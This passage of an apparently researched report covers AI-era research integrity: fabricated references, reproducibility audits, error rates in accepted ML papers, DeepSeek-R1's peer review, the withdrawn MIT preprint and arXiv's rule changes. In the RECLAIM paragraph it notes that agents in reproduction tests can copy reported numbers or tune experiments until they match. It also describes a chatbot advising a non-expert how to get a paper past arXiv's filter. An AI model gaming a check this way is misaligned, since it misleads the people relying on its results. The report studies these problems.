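| *Testing Our Foundations* | Computing education, mainly 2025 and 2026 | 30 fabricated references in 14 papers |

The 53 NeurIPS papers are 1% of the main track. At 55 references per paper, the NeurIPS 2025 papers had about 290,000 references, so 100 fabricated ones would be 0.03% of the total, less than a tenth of the estimated arXiv rate. The true figure is probably higher because the audit includes only the cases somebody found. Most of the affected papers had one or two fabricated references, although one had 13.

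False alarms are a serious problem for audits of this kind. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed only 30 of 464 candidates after a cautious check by hand. The other 94% were genuine or could not be proven fake. At SIGCSE, the field's largest conference in the data, confirmed cases rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

Automated reference checks can go badly wrong. In January 2026 İlter reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 arXiv surveys on language models could not be traced. In November İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, retracted that figure and put the rate at 0.14%, or 13 fabricated references out of 9,012. The original software had read references from PDFs, where missing spaces joined identifiers to the words after them, and it sometimes mistook fragments of tables for references. None of the 939 references it flagged was fabricated. It also failed to extract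 any references from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contained nine of the 13 fabricated references.

For the new audit, İlter took the references from the papers' LaTeX source, searched several databases and checked 326 doubtful cases individually, with help from an AI assistant. Nine of the 13 fabrications combined parts of real papers. One cited a well-known paper on language models, *Self-Refine*, under its correct arXiv number but with invented authors and the words "with GPT-4" added to the title. A tool that checks only whether the arXiv number exists would accept this citation.

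İlter's rate of 0.14% has a confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.25%, which lies below Zhao and colleagues' 0.39% for arXiv. But that interval treats references as independent, and 11 of the 13 fabricated references came from two papers. One more such paper in the sample could have raised the rate by half, so the two estimates may not conflict.

The disagreement over biomedical papers is larger. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises an audit by Topaz and colleagues, published in The Lancet, which found fabricated references in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference had risen by at least 2 percentage points in every collection, including PubMed Central. That rise equals one paper in 50, about nine times the Lancet figure for 2025. Their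 estimate would be too high if anything other than fabrication had made references harder to match since 2022, while audits that require proof of each case miss fabrications that nobody can confirm. Both methods show a steep rise, but the actual level is uncertain by roughly a factor of ten.

### Are preprints the cause?

Preprints are unlikely to be the main cause of fabricated references. arXiv was more than 30 years old when the share of unmatched references began to rise, and the steepest increase came in mid-2024, as language models began to search for sources as well as write text. Zhao and colleagues found that arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of machine writing tended to have more fabricated references, with a correlation of 0.44.

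Fields differ so much in how they use AI that the most useful comparison is within the life sciences. PubMed Central's peer-reviewed papers had a slightly higher rate of fabricated references than bioRxiv's preprints. The two collections cover different topics, so this doesn't show that peer review raises the rate, but if peer review reliably caught fabricated references, PubMed Central's rate should have been much lower.

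Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references and later appeared in journals. About 85% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. That figure leaves out preprints that journals rejected, some perhaps because of their references, so peer review may remove more than 15%. Even so, readers can't assume a journal has checked the reference list.

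arXiv's moderators catch some of these papers even though they don't audit references. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected submissions were fabricated, several times the rate in accepted ones. Yet Zhao and colleagues estimated that 79% of all fabricated references submitted to arXiv got through.

Preprints can help a fabricated reference spread. If one appears on arXiv, other authors may copy it months before a reviewer could notice it. Google Scholar also lists works it has found only in other papers' references, so a fake paper can get its own entry. Someone who looks up the reference may then take the entry as evidence that the paper exists. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have become steadily more common since 2024.

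Authors who cite fabricated references tend to be less experienced. On arXiv, last authors on papers with fabricated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on similar papers without unmatched references. By 2025, the gap in yearly output had largely closed. Fabricated references were also more common in papers with one author or a small team. If solo papers keep increasing as quickly as they did in 2026, fabricated references may become more common even if individual authors are as careful as before.

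Invented references also affect who gets credit. Real researchers named in fabricated references had published 69% more papers than those named in comparable genuine references. The genuine references in the same papers also favoured prominent researchers. This suggests that language models direct credit towards already well-known researchers, including through references that pass every check. The evidence is indirect, because nobody knows which of the genuine references a model suggested.

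Better tools could prevent many of these errors. Tay, a librarian who discusses arXiv's new one-year ban for authors who leave unchecked AI output in their papers, tested 100 references from AI search tools designed for academic work. The tools almost never invented a paper, because they retrieve real records and use ordinary code to check each reference. But they sometimes cited a real paper for a claim it doesn't support. That error is harder to detect than a fabricated title, and none of the audits above measures it.

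### Preprints in AI policy research

Research on AI policy also often cites preprints. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (2025) searched the Web of Science database for American publications from 2015 to 2024 with the keywords "AI" and "policy". Of the 6,252 it found, 2,363 (38%) cited at least one arXiv preprint. Only 3 of 108 (3%) did in 2015 and 18 of 223 (8%) in 2017, but from 2018 onwards the share averaged 41%.

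The search terms may have inflated these figures. In machine learning, a "policy" is the rule a system uses to choose its actions, so the search could easily have picked up technical papers on robots or games, which cite arXiv often. The count also treats a paper with one arXiv reference the same as one that relies mainly on preprints, and some of the cited preprints had probably already passed peer review.

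Preprints appear to have become a normal source for academics who write about AI policy. A policy adviser may therefore read a peer-reviewed article that relies in part on results no reviewer has examined. The adviser can find this out only by checking the references, and an arXiv number alone doesn't show whether a conference later accepted the cited paper.

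## Can results posted as preprints be checked and corrected?

Other researchers can check many AI preprints, but their success depends more on what the authors disclose than on whether a conference has accepted the paper. Reviewers seldom rerun experiments, and accepted papers still contain errors. Authors can correct a preprint at any time by posting a new version, but they withdraw few papers, and a false result can influence research and policy for months before anyone warns readers.

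### What does it take to check an AI result?

Reproduction means getting a paper's reported result again. In a typical machine learning paper, the authors train a model on some data and then test it on other data. Somebody who wants to repeat the experiment may need five things:

| Needed | What it provides | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The exact procedure, including steps the paper leaves out | The checker has to rebuild the method from the text |
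| Data | The examples for training and testing | A different result may come from different data |
| Model weights | The numbers a model learned in training | The checker has to train the model again before testing it |
| Settings | Choices such as the number of training steps | A small difference can change the result |
| Compute | Enough processors to run the experiment | Even a complete description is no help |

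A reader who has the code and data can rerun the experiment and see whether it produces the numbers in the paper. Rebuilding the work from the text alone is much harder, but it also tests whether the description is complete and whether the method works when someone else programs it.

A rerun can also repeat the original mistake. One common mistake is data leakage, in which information about the test answers gets into the training data. Suppose a model is right on 80% of new examples, but a fifth of the test examples were also in its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score 84% (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 100), and anyone who reruns the code will get the same score. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, warned that leakage had led to overoptimistic results in many sciences that adopted machine learning. A checker who rebuilds the experiment is more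 likely to notice the overlap, but only if they make a new split between training and test data.

NeurIPS tried to make checking routine in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) describes its programme, which combined a policy on submitting code, a challenge inviting the whole community to reproduce papers, and a checklist that authors filled in when they submitted. It also points out that several teams may have to show that a result is false before researchers reject it. A single failed attempt to reproduce a result is weak evidence, because the person who tried may have made a mistake.

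### Rebuilding 255 papers by hand

The most thorough early evidence comes from Raff (2019), *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, which reports one person's attempts to implement 255 papers without looking at their authors' code. The papers dated from 1984 to 2017, and each proposed at least one new method. Raff counted an attempt as successful if the new code confirmed at least 75% of a paper's claims. For very large speed-ups, the right order of magnitude was enough, so a 300-fold speed-up could confirm a claimed 700-fold one.

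By this standard, Raff reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%. Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were associated with successful reproduction. The table shows some of the results. The p-value is the chance of seeing an association at least this strong if there were none.

| Feature | Relation to success | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Papers that needed fewer readings did better | below 0.001 |
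| Settings specified | Papers that gave them did better | below 0.001 |
| Equations per page | Papers with more equations did worse | 0.004 |
| Authors had released code | None found | 0.213 |
| Type of venue, including technical reports | None found | 0.631 |
| Year of publication | None found | 0.964 |

The result for venue type comes closest to a comparison of reviewed and unreviewed work. When a paper had appeared in several forms, Raff used the most complete one, so the technical reports in the sample were generally papers that had not gone on to a conference or journal. They were not significantly harder to reproduce than the other papers. That doesn't prove the two groups were equally reproducible. Raff also chose papers that looked interesting or useful, so the unreviewed reports in the sample were probably better than the average preprint.

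The finding on code means that papers with released code were not noticeably clearer than papers whose code was kept private. It doesn't mean that releasing code is useless, because Raff deliberately avoided using it. The readability result is less informative than its tiny p-value suggests. Raff measured readability by how many times a paper had to be read before the implementation seemed complete, and a paper that is hard to implement will get more readings.

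Help from authors made a large difference. Raff contacted authors about 50 papers and received replies about 26. Raff reproduced 22 of those 26, but only one of the 24 whose authors didn't reply. These 50 papers seem to have been harder than the others, since Raff reproduced 46% of them and 68% of the rest. Authors who reply may also write more careful papers, and Raff notes that a reply may simply have encouraged another try. Still, most of the likely reasons for failure that Raff lists are things an author could clear up in a message, such as ambiguous notation, a missing step or an unstated setting. Raff therefore saw value in "living" papers that authors keep updating, which arXiv allows and printed proceedings do not.

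Computing requirements were a separate obstacle. Raff had access to a computing cluster but never reproduced a paper that needed one. The longest successful attempt took four and a half years, on and off, so a failed attempt may only mean that the checker stopped too soon. Raff rarely suspected that a result was false.

One person made all 255 attempts, and someone with a different background might have found different papers difficult. The 63.5% may also be too high for machine learning as a whole, since a sizeable part of the sample consisted of well-known methods that Raff could look up in lecture notes and other teaching material. The figure also predates the large language models that now dominate the field and usually need a cluster to train.

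### Can AI agents do the checking?

AI agents could remove the main limit on Raff's approach, which was one person's time. *PaperBench* (2025) is a test of whether they can rebuild AI research from scratch. Its developers worked with the original authors of each paper to validate a detailed marking scheme, called a rubric. As *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) explains, the rubric is a tree of pass-or-fail criteria, and a language model grades the agent's work and combines the marks into a weighted score:

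score = Σ wᵢ·xᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the agent meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1.

A high score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent confirmed a paper's findings. Suppose, with invented weights, that writing the code counts for 50%, running it for 20% and matching the reported results for 30%. An agent whose code is correct and runs, but whose results all differ from the paper's, would score 70%. The same agent would score 100% on Code-Dev, a cheaper version of PaperBench that grades only the code, without running it. Code-Dev measures how well an agent can turn a description into a program, but it doesn't test whether the paper's results are right.

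Another benchmark, CORE-Bench, tests whether an agent can rerun a paper's code. The agent receives the code and data and must answer questions that require getting the code to work. The difficulty is mostly in getting old software to run, and an agent could get a perfect score without detecting leakage.

By 2026 researchers were turning from small test sets to large audits. Abubakar Abid wrote a post on the blog of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, about the lessons of reproducing 2,200 ICML papers. That is nearly nine times Raff's sample and equal in number to a third of the papers ICML accepted in 2026. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026), which cites Abid's post, involves papers' authors in an audit by agents. Raff's experience suggests that involving them is sensible, because an author can often tell whether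 a failure comes from the agent, the paper or a missing detail.

*ReproRepo* (2026) uses the problem reports, called issues, that people file on GitHub, where many researchers publish their code. These reports come from people who tried to use the code, and they are easy to collect. But popular projects get more reports than obscure ones, so a project with none may be sound or may never have had a user.

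*RECLAIM* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce a paper's claims, a stricter goal than producing working code. In such tests, an agent that has read the paper can copy the reported numbers or adjust the experiment until it produces them. A matching number is therefore convincing only if a person or another program also checks how the agent arrived at it.

### How many mistakes do accepted papers contain?

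A checker can find some errors just by reading the paper. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 read 2,500 randomly chosen papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR). They told it to look for objective mistakes in formulas, calculations, tables and statements of fact, and to ignore matters of opinion such as novelty or writing quality. A second pass removed likely false alarms and marked the mistakes that could change a result or seriously mislead a reader.

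| Venue | Papers | Flagged mistakes per paper | Change over time | Papers with a potentially serious mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1,600 | 4.5 | 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 | 23.8% |
| NeurIPS | 500 | 4.7 | 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 | 30.8% |
| TMLR | 400 | 5.3 | 5.0 in 2022–23 to 5.5 in 2025 | 36.0% |

Many of these mistakes are trivial, such as a robotics paper giving the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. Others are more serious. An ICLR 2020 paper on control relied on an invalid step in probability theory, which undermined three of its four main theoretical results. Another ICLR paper stated a false theorem, and a human checker found a simple counterexample.

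Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To find out how many mistakes the software misses, they planted 90 in altered copies of five of their own papers. It found 60% of them. These two figures give a rough estimate of the true number of mistakes per paper:

4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 6.5

The estimate assumes that planted mistakes are as easy to find as real ones, but nobody knows whether they are. The precision figure also comes only from papers in which the software had flagged something serious, and the people who judged the software had also built it. The share of papers with serious mistakes is even less certain. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the software rated 76 as serious and the human checkers rated 86 as serious, but both rated only 62 as serious.

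The rise in mistakes over time is harder to dismiss, though its cause is unclear. Longer appendices would give the software more text to search, so Bianchi and colleagues repeated the NeurIPS analysis on the first ten pages of each paper, and the number of mistakes still rose. They suggest that authors and reviewers are short of time. But newer papers could also differ in ways that cause more false alarms, and the hand check was too small to test the software's precision year by year.

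All 2,500 papers had passed peer review, so the study shows that review misses many mistakes, just as it misses fabricated references, but not whether preprints are worse. Running the software on the first arXiv version of each accepted paper and on the final one would show how many mistakes disappear between them. Preprints that no conference accepted could be checked as a second group. The software costs less than $0.50 per paper, so running it on all 136,823 computer science articles that arXiv received in 2025 would cost under $70,000.

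The software can also help correct mistakes. It proposed fixes for 207 of the 240 confirmed mistakes, and 75.8% of those fixes were right. It therefore proposed correct fixes for about 65% of all the confirmed mistakes, although Bianchi and colleagues give the share as 75.8% in their abstract.

Checkers of this kind can overlook missing information, which matters for reproduction. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted something false. Psychology papers differ from AI papers, and Litvak didn't count false alarms. But missing information was also the most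 common reason Raff couldn't rebuild a method. Software that reads a paper can find a wrong formula fairly well, but it may overlook a missing setting that would make the experiment fail, so a person or an agent still has to try the experiment.

### Company reports: GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1

Companies describe many of their most important models in technical reports that they post online. These reports often give outsiders less information than academic papers do. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report gave test scores but withheld the model's size, training data and training method. Other researchers could test the model and compare their results with the reported scores, but they couldn't rebuild it or search its training data for the test questions. The report was still the most cited AI preprint in the 2023 ranking by Zhang and colleagues.

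The Chinese company DeepSeek was more open about R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. In January 2025 it published a preprint and released the model's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware could run it. It submitted the paper to Nature on 14 February, according to SCMP's *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed* (2025). Eight reviewers commented over several rounds, and Nature published the paper on 17 September.

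Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek clarified its documentation in response to the reviewers. It added safety information and technical details, including the kinds of data it had used, and toned down language that made the model sound human. In the supplementary material, DeepSeek disclosed for the first time that training R1 had cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the model it was built on.

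Reviewers also put on record the disputed question of whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models, as OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, which may include text from other AI systems. The reviewers couldn't verify this because DeepSeek didn't publish the training data. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer who works at Hugging Face, couldn't be completely sure that the denial was right. Tunstall was reassured mainly by other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method, which suggested that it worked well enough without OpenAI's data.

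The published paper gives enough detail for readers to calculate some figures themselves. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, report that an early version, R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or 1.6 passes through the data. The training set must have held about 208,000 questions (10,400 × 32 ÷ 1.6). With 16 answers to each question at every step, the model produced about 5.3 million answers in training. A laboratory repeating the work can use such figures to plan its own run, but it would have to find its own questions because DeepSeek released only samples of the data.

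*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, by an AI governance researcher, questions R1's claims about cost and originality as well as the paper's review, and calls for mandatory documentation of training data and independent audits. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* quotes another of the R1 paper's reviewers, from Arizona State University, who thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the model.

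OpenAI described GPT-3 in a peer-reviewed paper at NeurIPS 2020, so R1 looks more like a return to an earlier practice than the first major language model to go through peer review, as news reports called it. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, urged other companies to submit their models to peer review, but it is unclear whether any leading developer has done so with a comparable model. The incentive is weak, because by the time Nature published the paper, R1 had 10.9 million downloads and other laboratories had been building on its method for months.

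### What was lost with Papers with Code?

Researchers also lost a tool for finding the code behind a preprint when Meta, its owner at the time, closed Papers with Code in July 2025. The free website linked papers to their code and data and ranked methods by their scores on standard tests. It became popular after 2018. According to Coursera, one of its creators once said it had more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards.

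The old data are still public, but according to the rival site CodeSOTA, the maintained leaderboards disappeared, along with the programming interface that let other software query them. When researchers claim in a preprint to have the best result on a test, readers now have more trouble finding the previous best. Hugging Face's list of popular new papers links to their code but does not record results. In *Reviving Papers with Code*, the Hugging Face engineer nielz_r described a replacement in which AI agents read papers and fill in the leaderboards. At that stage, nielz_r was checking the entries personally and had covered only high-impact papers, so the project was far from a full substitute.

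The closure of Papers with Code made claims harder to compare, but the site had not provided quality control. Its leaderboards mostly repeated scores that authors reported for their own work, and the code it linked to did not necessarily work.

### How do authors correct a preprint?

Posting a corrected version on arXiv is quicker than correcting a journal article, but anyone who downloaded the earlier version won't know about the correction unless they check arXiv again.

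Readers can't edit a preprint or attach a warning to it, so they must object elsewhere. Some post their own preprints, as Renault and colleagues did in their dispute with Kusumegi and colleagues over language models and productivity. Others write on social media or on PubPeer, a site for public comments on papers. Such criticism can be fast and detailed, but someone who opens the original on arXiv may never learn of the criticism.

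The last resort is withdrawal. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024), one of whom works for arXiv, collected all withdrawals up to September 2024 in a dataset called WithdrarXiv, which covers more than 14,000 papers, about 0.6% of everything on arXiv at the time. The dataset has 16,395 entries because some authors withdrew a paper, reposted it and withdrew it again. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort the authors' explanations into ten groups, and its labels closely matched human labels on a sample of 1,620.

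| Reason | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Critical errors in facts, methods or proofs | 6,018 | 37% |
| Incomplete work | 3,143 | 19% |
| Absorbed into another paper | 2,843 | 17% |
| Plagiarism | 136 | 1% |
| Breach of arXiv policy | 134 | 1% |
| All other reasons, or none given | 4,121 | 25% |

Authors had withdrawn 1.3% of papers in machine learning (cs.LG) and 1.5% in computer vision, compared with 4.7% in combinatorics and 8.0% in differential geometry. Mathematicians don't necessarily make more mistakes. A gap in the proof of the main theorem usually leaves nothing to publish, whereas a machine learning paper with a faulty experiment may have others that are still valid. Mathematicians may also be quicker to tell a colleague that a proof is wrong, because they can confirm the error by reading the proof.

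Withdrawals remove only a small part of the flawed work in AI. If 37% of withdrawals in cs.LG were due to errors, authors withdrew about 0.5% of the category's papers for that reason. Bianchi and colleagues' software flagged a potentially serious mistake in 24% to 36% of accepted papers, depending on the venue. Most of those mistakes call for a correction rather than a withdrawal. But if even one in ten of the flagged papers warranted withdrawal, the rate of withdrawals for errors should be at least five times as high.

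The explanations are also often too vague for someone who has built on a withdrawn paper to know which part to distrust. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) describes filtering the 6,018 entries about critical errors to build a test set. Only 1,225 clearly identified the error, and many comments gave little more detail than that the paper contained mistakes.

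Rao and colleagues left it to future research to measure how often people cite withdrawn preprints. Some people probably do, because the earlier versions stay online and citations made before a withdrawal don't mention it. Rao and colleagues cite a 1990 study of medical papers that attributed continued citation of retracted work to scarce information and inconsistent labelling. arXiv does label withdrawals clearly on the paper's page, but search engines and AI systems that stored an earlier copy may miss the label.

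### The preprint that MIT disowned

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a second-year PhD student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation" on arXiv. MIT dates the preprint to November, though some press reports say December. The paper described how an AI tool for inventing materials had affected work at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, it reported that researchers with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations.

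People wanted this kind of evidence because there was plenty of speculation about AI speeding up science but very little data from real laboratories, and the paper looked like a large experiment with precise results. Futurism recounts that The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic covered it. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* adds The Economist and notes that two of MIT's leading economists praised the paper. The European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress both referred to it. Toner-Rodgers also submitted it to the Quarterly Journal of Economics, one of the most prestigious journals in the field, but no journal had published it.

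Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT professors thanked in a footnote to the paper, became concerned about its validity and alerted the university, which began a confidential review in early February 2025. MIT kept the outcome confidential, but on 16 May it said in a public statement, *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Toner-Rodgers had by then left the university. Acemoglu and Autor said they were speaking publicly because the paper, though unpublished, was affecting discussions and forecasts about AI in science.

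The correction was slow and incomplete. MIT's announcement came about six months after the paper's release. The university had been investigating for the last three of those months, but confidentiality kept readers from knowing. MIT told Toner-Rodgers to ask arXiv to withdraw the paper. When no request followed, MIT asked arXiv to mark it as withdrawn, although it understood that only authors could make such requests. arXiv's administrators do sometimes remove papers themselves, as several entries in WithdrarXiv show, but mostly for plagiarism or breaches of policy. Other economists learned that they shouldn't rely on the paper, but MIT cited student privacy law and didn't explain what was wrong with the data, so they couldn't tell how they might have spotted the problem.

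It is fair to blame the preprint system for the paper's reach. If Toner-Rodgers had waited for the journal's decision, the press and the central bank would probably not have cited the paper during those months. Even so, a referee might not have caught the problem. Referees can ask for more analysis, but they normally assume that the data exist. These data supposedly came from inside a private company, so outsiders could not compare them with anything. They could have checked the result without an expensive computer, but they needed access to the records, or just confirmation from the company that the experiment had taken place.

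### Would peer review have prevented these failures?

Skipping peer review is probably not the main cause of ordinary technical mistakes in preprints. Every paper in Bianchi and colleagues' sample had been reviewed, and they still averaged more than four flagged mistakes each. Preprints may well contain more, because authors revise their papers in response to reviewers, but they would have to contain far more for the lack of review to account for most of the mistakes.

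Failures to reproduce a result have even less to do with review. Raff found no significant difference in reproducibility between types of venue, and the obstacles were missing details and a lack of compute. A conference can require authors to supply the details, which NeurIPS began to encourage in 2019. A preprint server could do the same, but neither can give a university the thousands of processors that a company used. For the largest models, other researchers can realistically test the released weights or repeat the method on a smaller scale, as other laboratories did with R1.

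Peer review is most useful when an author has information and no other reason to share it. DeepSeek answered questions from Nature's referees that its R1 preprint had left open, while OpenAI faced no such questions from a journal about its GPT-4 report. Nature still published the R1 paper without the training data, however, and a company that doesn't need a journal publication can avoid referees' questions by not submitting its paper.

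Skipping review does the most harm when a claim is surprising, the data are private and people outside the field want to use the result at once. All three were true in the MIT case. A policy adviser who reads a preprint like that can't repeat the analysis, but can ask whether anyone other than the author has seen the data. Skipping conference review matters much less for a typical machine learning preprint with public code and data, because a sceptical reader can run the experiment.

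## What has arXiv changed in its rules, and has it worked?

arXiv tightened its rules five times between October 2025 and October 2026, yet monthly submissions still rose by about half over that year. Volume is not the only test, though. arXiv also wants to save its volunteer moderators' time and keep out papers whose authors never checked what a language model had written. There is much less evidence about whether it has managed either.

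| In force from | Rule | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | Acceptance by a peer-reviewed venue before posting | Authors of review articles and position papers in computer science |
| 21 January 2026 | Endorsement by an established author, because an academic email address alone no longer suffices | First-time submitters in a field |
| February 2026 | A full English version | Authors writing in other languages |
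| May 2026 | A one-year ban for unchecked AI output | All authors of the paper |
| 1 October 2026 | Two submissions a month | Every submitter |

### Peer review first for surveys and position papers

arXiv's computer science section now considers review articles (surveys of existing research) and position papers (arguments for a point of view) only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review. Boboris announced the rule in *Attention Authors*, a post on arXiv's blog. Authors have to supply proof of acceptance, and The Decoder reports that arXiv will probably reject papers without it.

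arXiv's stated reason was a flood of low-effort papers that were "little more than annotated bibliographies, with no substantial discussion of open research issues", as 404 Media reported. Surveys are an obvious thing to automate, since the author needs no experiment or proof. But arXiv gave no figures to show that surveys were the main problem.

In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Yanai Elazar and Maria Antoniak used a language model, Gemma 2, to separate reviews, surveys and position papers from other papers from 2020 to 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. On 140 papers that they had labelled by hand, the model found 91% of the reviews, and 93% of the papers it classified as reviews were reviews. Titles and abstracts were a sensible basis because, according to an arXiv insider, arXiv's own first filter uses only these. A human moderator then decides about the papers it flags.

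Elazar and Antoniak used two methods to estimate how much of each group was machine-written. The first, Alpha, uses the adjectives in a whole collection of abstracts to estimate what share a language model wrote, but it does not classify individual papers. The second was Pangram, the commercial detector described earlier, which they ran on 100 papers from each month.

Alpha raised false alarms. For papers from 2020 to 2022, nearly all of them older than ChatGPT, it put the machine-written share at 13.1% for reviews and 1.9% for other papers. Left alone, that error would have made reviews look far worse than they were. Elazar and Antoniak removed it with a standard correction, where f is the false-alarm rate:

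true share = (measured share − f) ÷ (1 − f)

For example, a measured share of 37.6% for reviews becomes (0.376 − 0.131) ÷ 0.869 = 28.2%. Pangram flagged none of the older papers, so its results needed no correction. The table gives the results for computer science.

| | Reviews, surveys and position papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written, 2023 (Alpha) | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Machine-written, 2025 (Alpha) | 28.2% | 18.9% |
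| Machine-written, 2023 (Pangram) | 7.4% | 2.7% |
| Machine-written, 2025 (Pangram) | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| All papers, 2025 | 12,133 | 141,775 |
| Machine-written papers, 2025 (Alpha) | 3,420 | 26,736 |
| Machine-written papers, 2025 (Pangram) | 4,783 | 26,801 |

arXiv was therefore right that machine-written text is more common in reviews. But there are so many more papers of other kinds that, on Pangram's figures, they include 5.6 times as many machine-written ones. Alpha makes it 7.8 times.

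The Pangram figures are not entirely consistent. The 4,783 papers are 39% of all reviews, not 43.3%, and the 26,801 are 19% of the rest, not 23.3%. The percentages would give about 5,250 and 33,000, a ratio of 6.3, so the conclusion still holds. The 43.3% is also based on only about a hundred reviews, so its margin of error is around ten points.

"Machine-written" is a strong term for what these methods detect. Elazar and Antoniak counted a paper if Pangram labeled it "possibly" AI-written, and they mostly tested abstracts, which many authors polish with a language model. When they ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers with flagged abstracts, it flagged only 58%. The share was lower for reviews (51%) than for other papers (59%), so review authors may be more likely to use a model for the abstract alone. Reviews still had the higher rate of machine-written text overall.

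### Was the rule aimed at the right papers?

Elazar and Antoniak conclude that the rule makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time, because on the raw counts, banning everything except reviews would save more. This is a fair point about volume, but a rule can be worthwhile without solving most of the problem. Reviews were 8% of computer science papers in 2025 and 15% of the machine-written ones, so the rule catches about twice as many machine-written papers as a random cut of the same size would. However, it also applies to some 7,350 reviews that Pangram would not have flagged.

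A more serious limitation is that their data cover only papers arXiv posted, because their requests for data on rejected submissions were unsuccessful. Only arXiv can check whether moderators were already rejecting many weak surveys. If they were, surveys took up more of their time than the number posted suggests.

The rule affects some categories much more than others. Reviews and position papers made up 49.2% of sampled papers in Computers and Society (cs.CY), 23.4% in software engineering and 15.8% in cs.AI, but only 5.7% in machine learning and 2.4% in computer vision. Elazar and Antoniak therefore warn that Computers and Society could lose half its papers.

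The category could lose at most 49% of its papers, because authors can still post a survey once a journal or conference has accepted it. About 77% of the computer science preprints in Lin and colleagues' sample were eventually published. If these papers were published at the same rate, the category would permanently lose about 11% (0.49 × 0.23), and another 38% would appear late. Surveys and position papers may be published less often than that, because many conferences want new results.

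For some authors, a delay is nearly as bad as a rejection. Someone writing a position paper on an AI bill needs readers before the vote, but a journal may take a year. People who work on AI governance often write position papers, since their arguments seldom depend on experiments. Early-career researchers without access to large computers may find a survey the most practical way to contribute. They can post it on another server or a personal website, but fewer machine learning researchers will see it there.

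The rule on review and position papers could not have slowed arXiv's growth for long. Even if it had kept out every such paper, computer science submissions were growing fast enough in 2026 to make up the number in less than four months.

### Why is an academic email address no longer enough?

Well before arXiv changed its endorsement rule, Ginsparg became worried about who was submitting papers. Singh (2025) describes a hike on which Ginsparg's son asked a chatbot how to publicise a "new theory of the universe". In less than five minutes, the chatbot wrote an abstract and a complete LaTeX paper with figures and references, gave instructions for submitting to arXiv, and advised an author with no expertise to register with an institutional email address.

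An institutional email address was always weak evidence that someone does research, because alumni and hospital staff have them too. It worked as a filter while few outsiders had heard of arXiv or could produce something that looked like a paper. Ginsparg told Singh that arXiv's rejection rate had been low and stable for years but had climbed sharply since 2023. Most of the increase came from new submitters rather than from established authors lowering their standards.

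Since 21 January 2026, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, as Jones (2026) reports. People who had already posted in the same section are exempt. Ralph Wijers, an astronomer at the University of Amsterdam, told Jones that the change was an attempt to stop a rise in fraudulent submissions.

An endorser who knows a newcomer can judge whether the newcomer understands their own paper, which can't be judged from an email address. But the endorsement rule makes entry harder for people outside established research groups, including some with good ideas. An engineer working alone, for example, may have to ask strangers for an endorsement.

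Submissions kept growing after the rule took effect in January 2026, and in March arXiv received more than 30,000 in a month for the first time. They might have grown even faster under the old rule. To find out, arXiv would have to compare submissions and rejections among first-time authors before and after the change.

In February, arXiv also began requiring a full English version of any paper written in another language. The rule is unlikely to have much effect on total submissions, because most arXiv papers are already in English.

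### The one-year ban

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced that arXiv would ban authors who submit unchecked AI output. arXiv's code of conduct already made every author fully responsible for a paper's contents, however they were produced (FlowingData, 2026). Authors may still use AI, and the ban applies only if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check the results.

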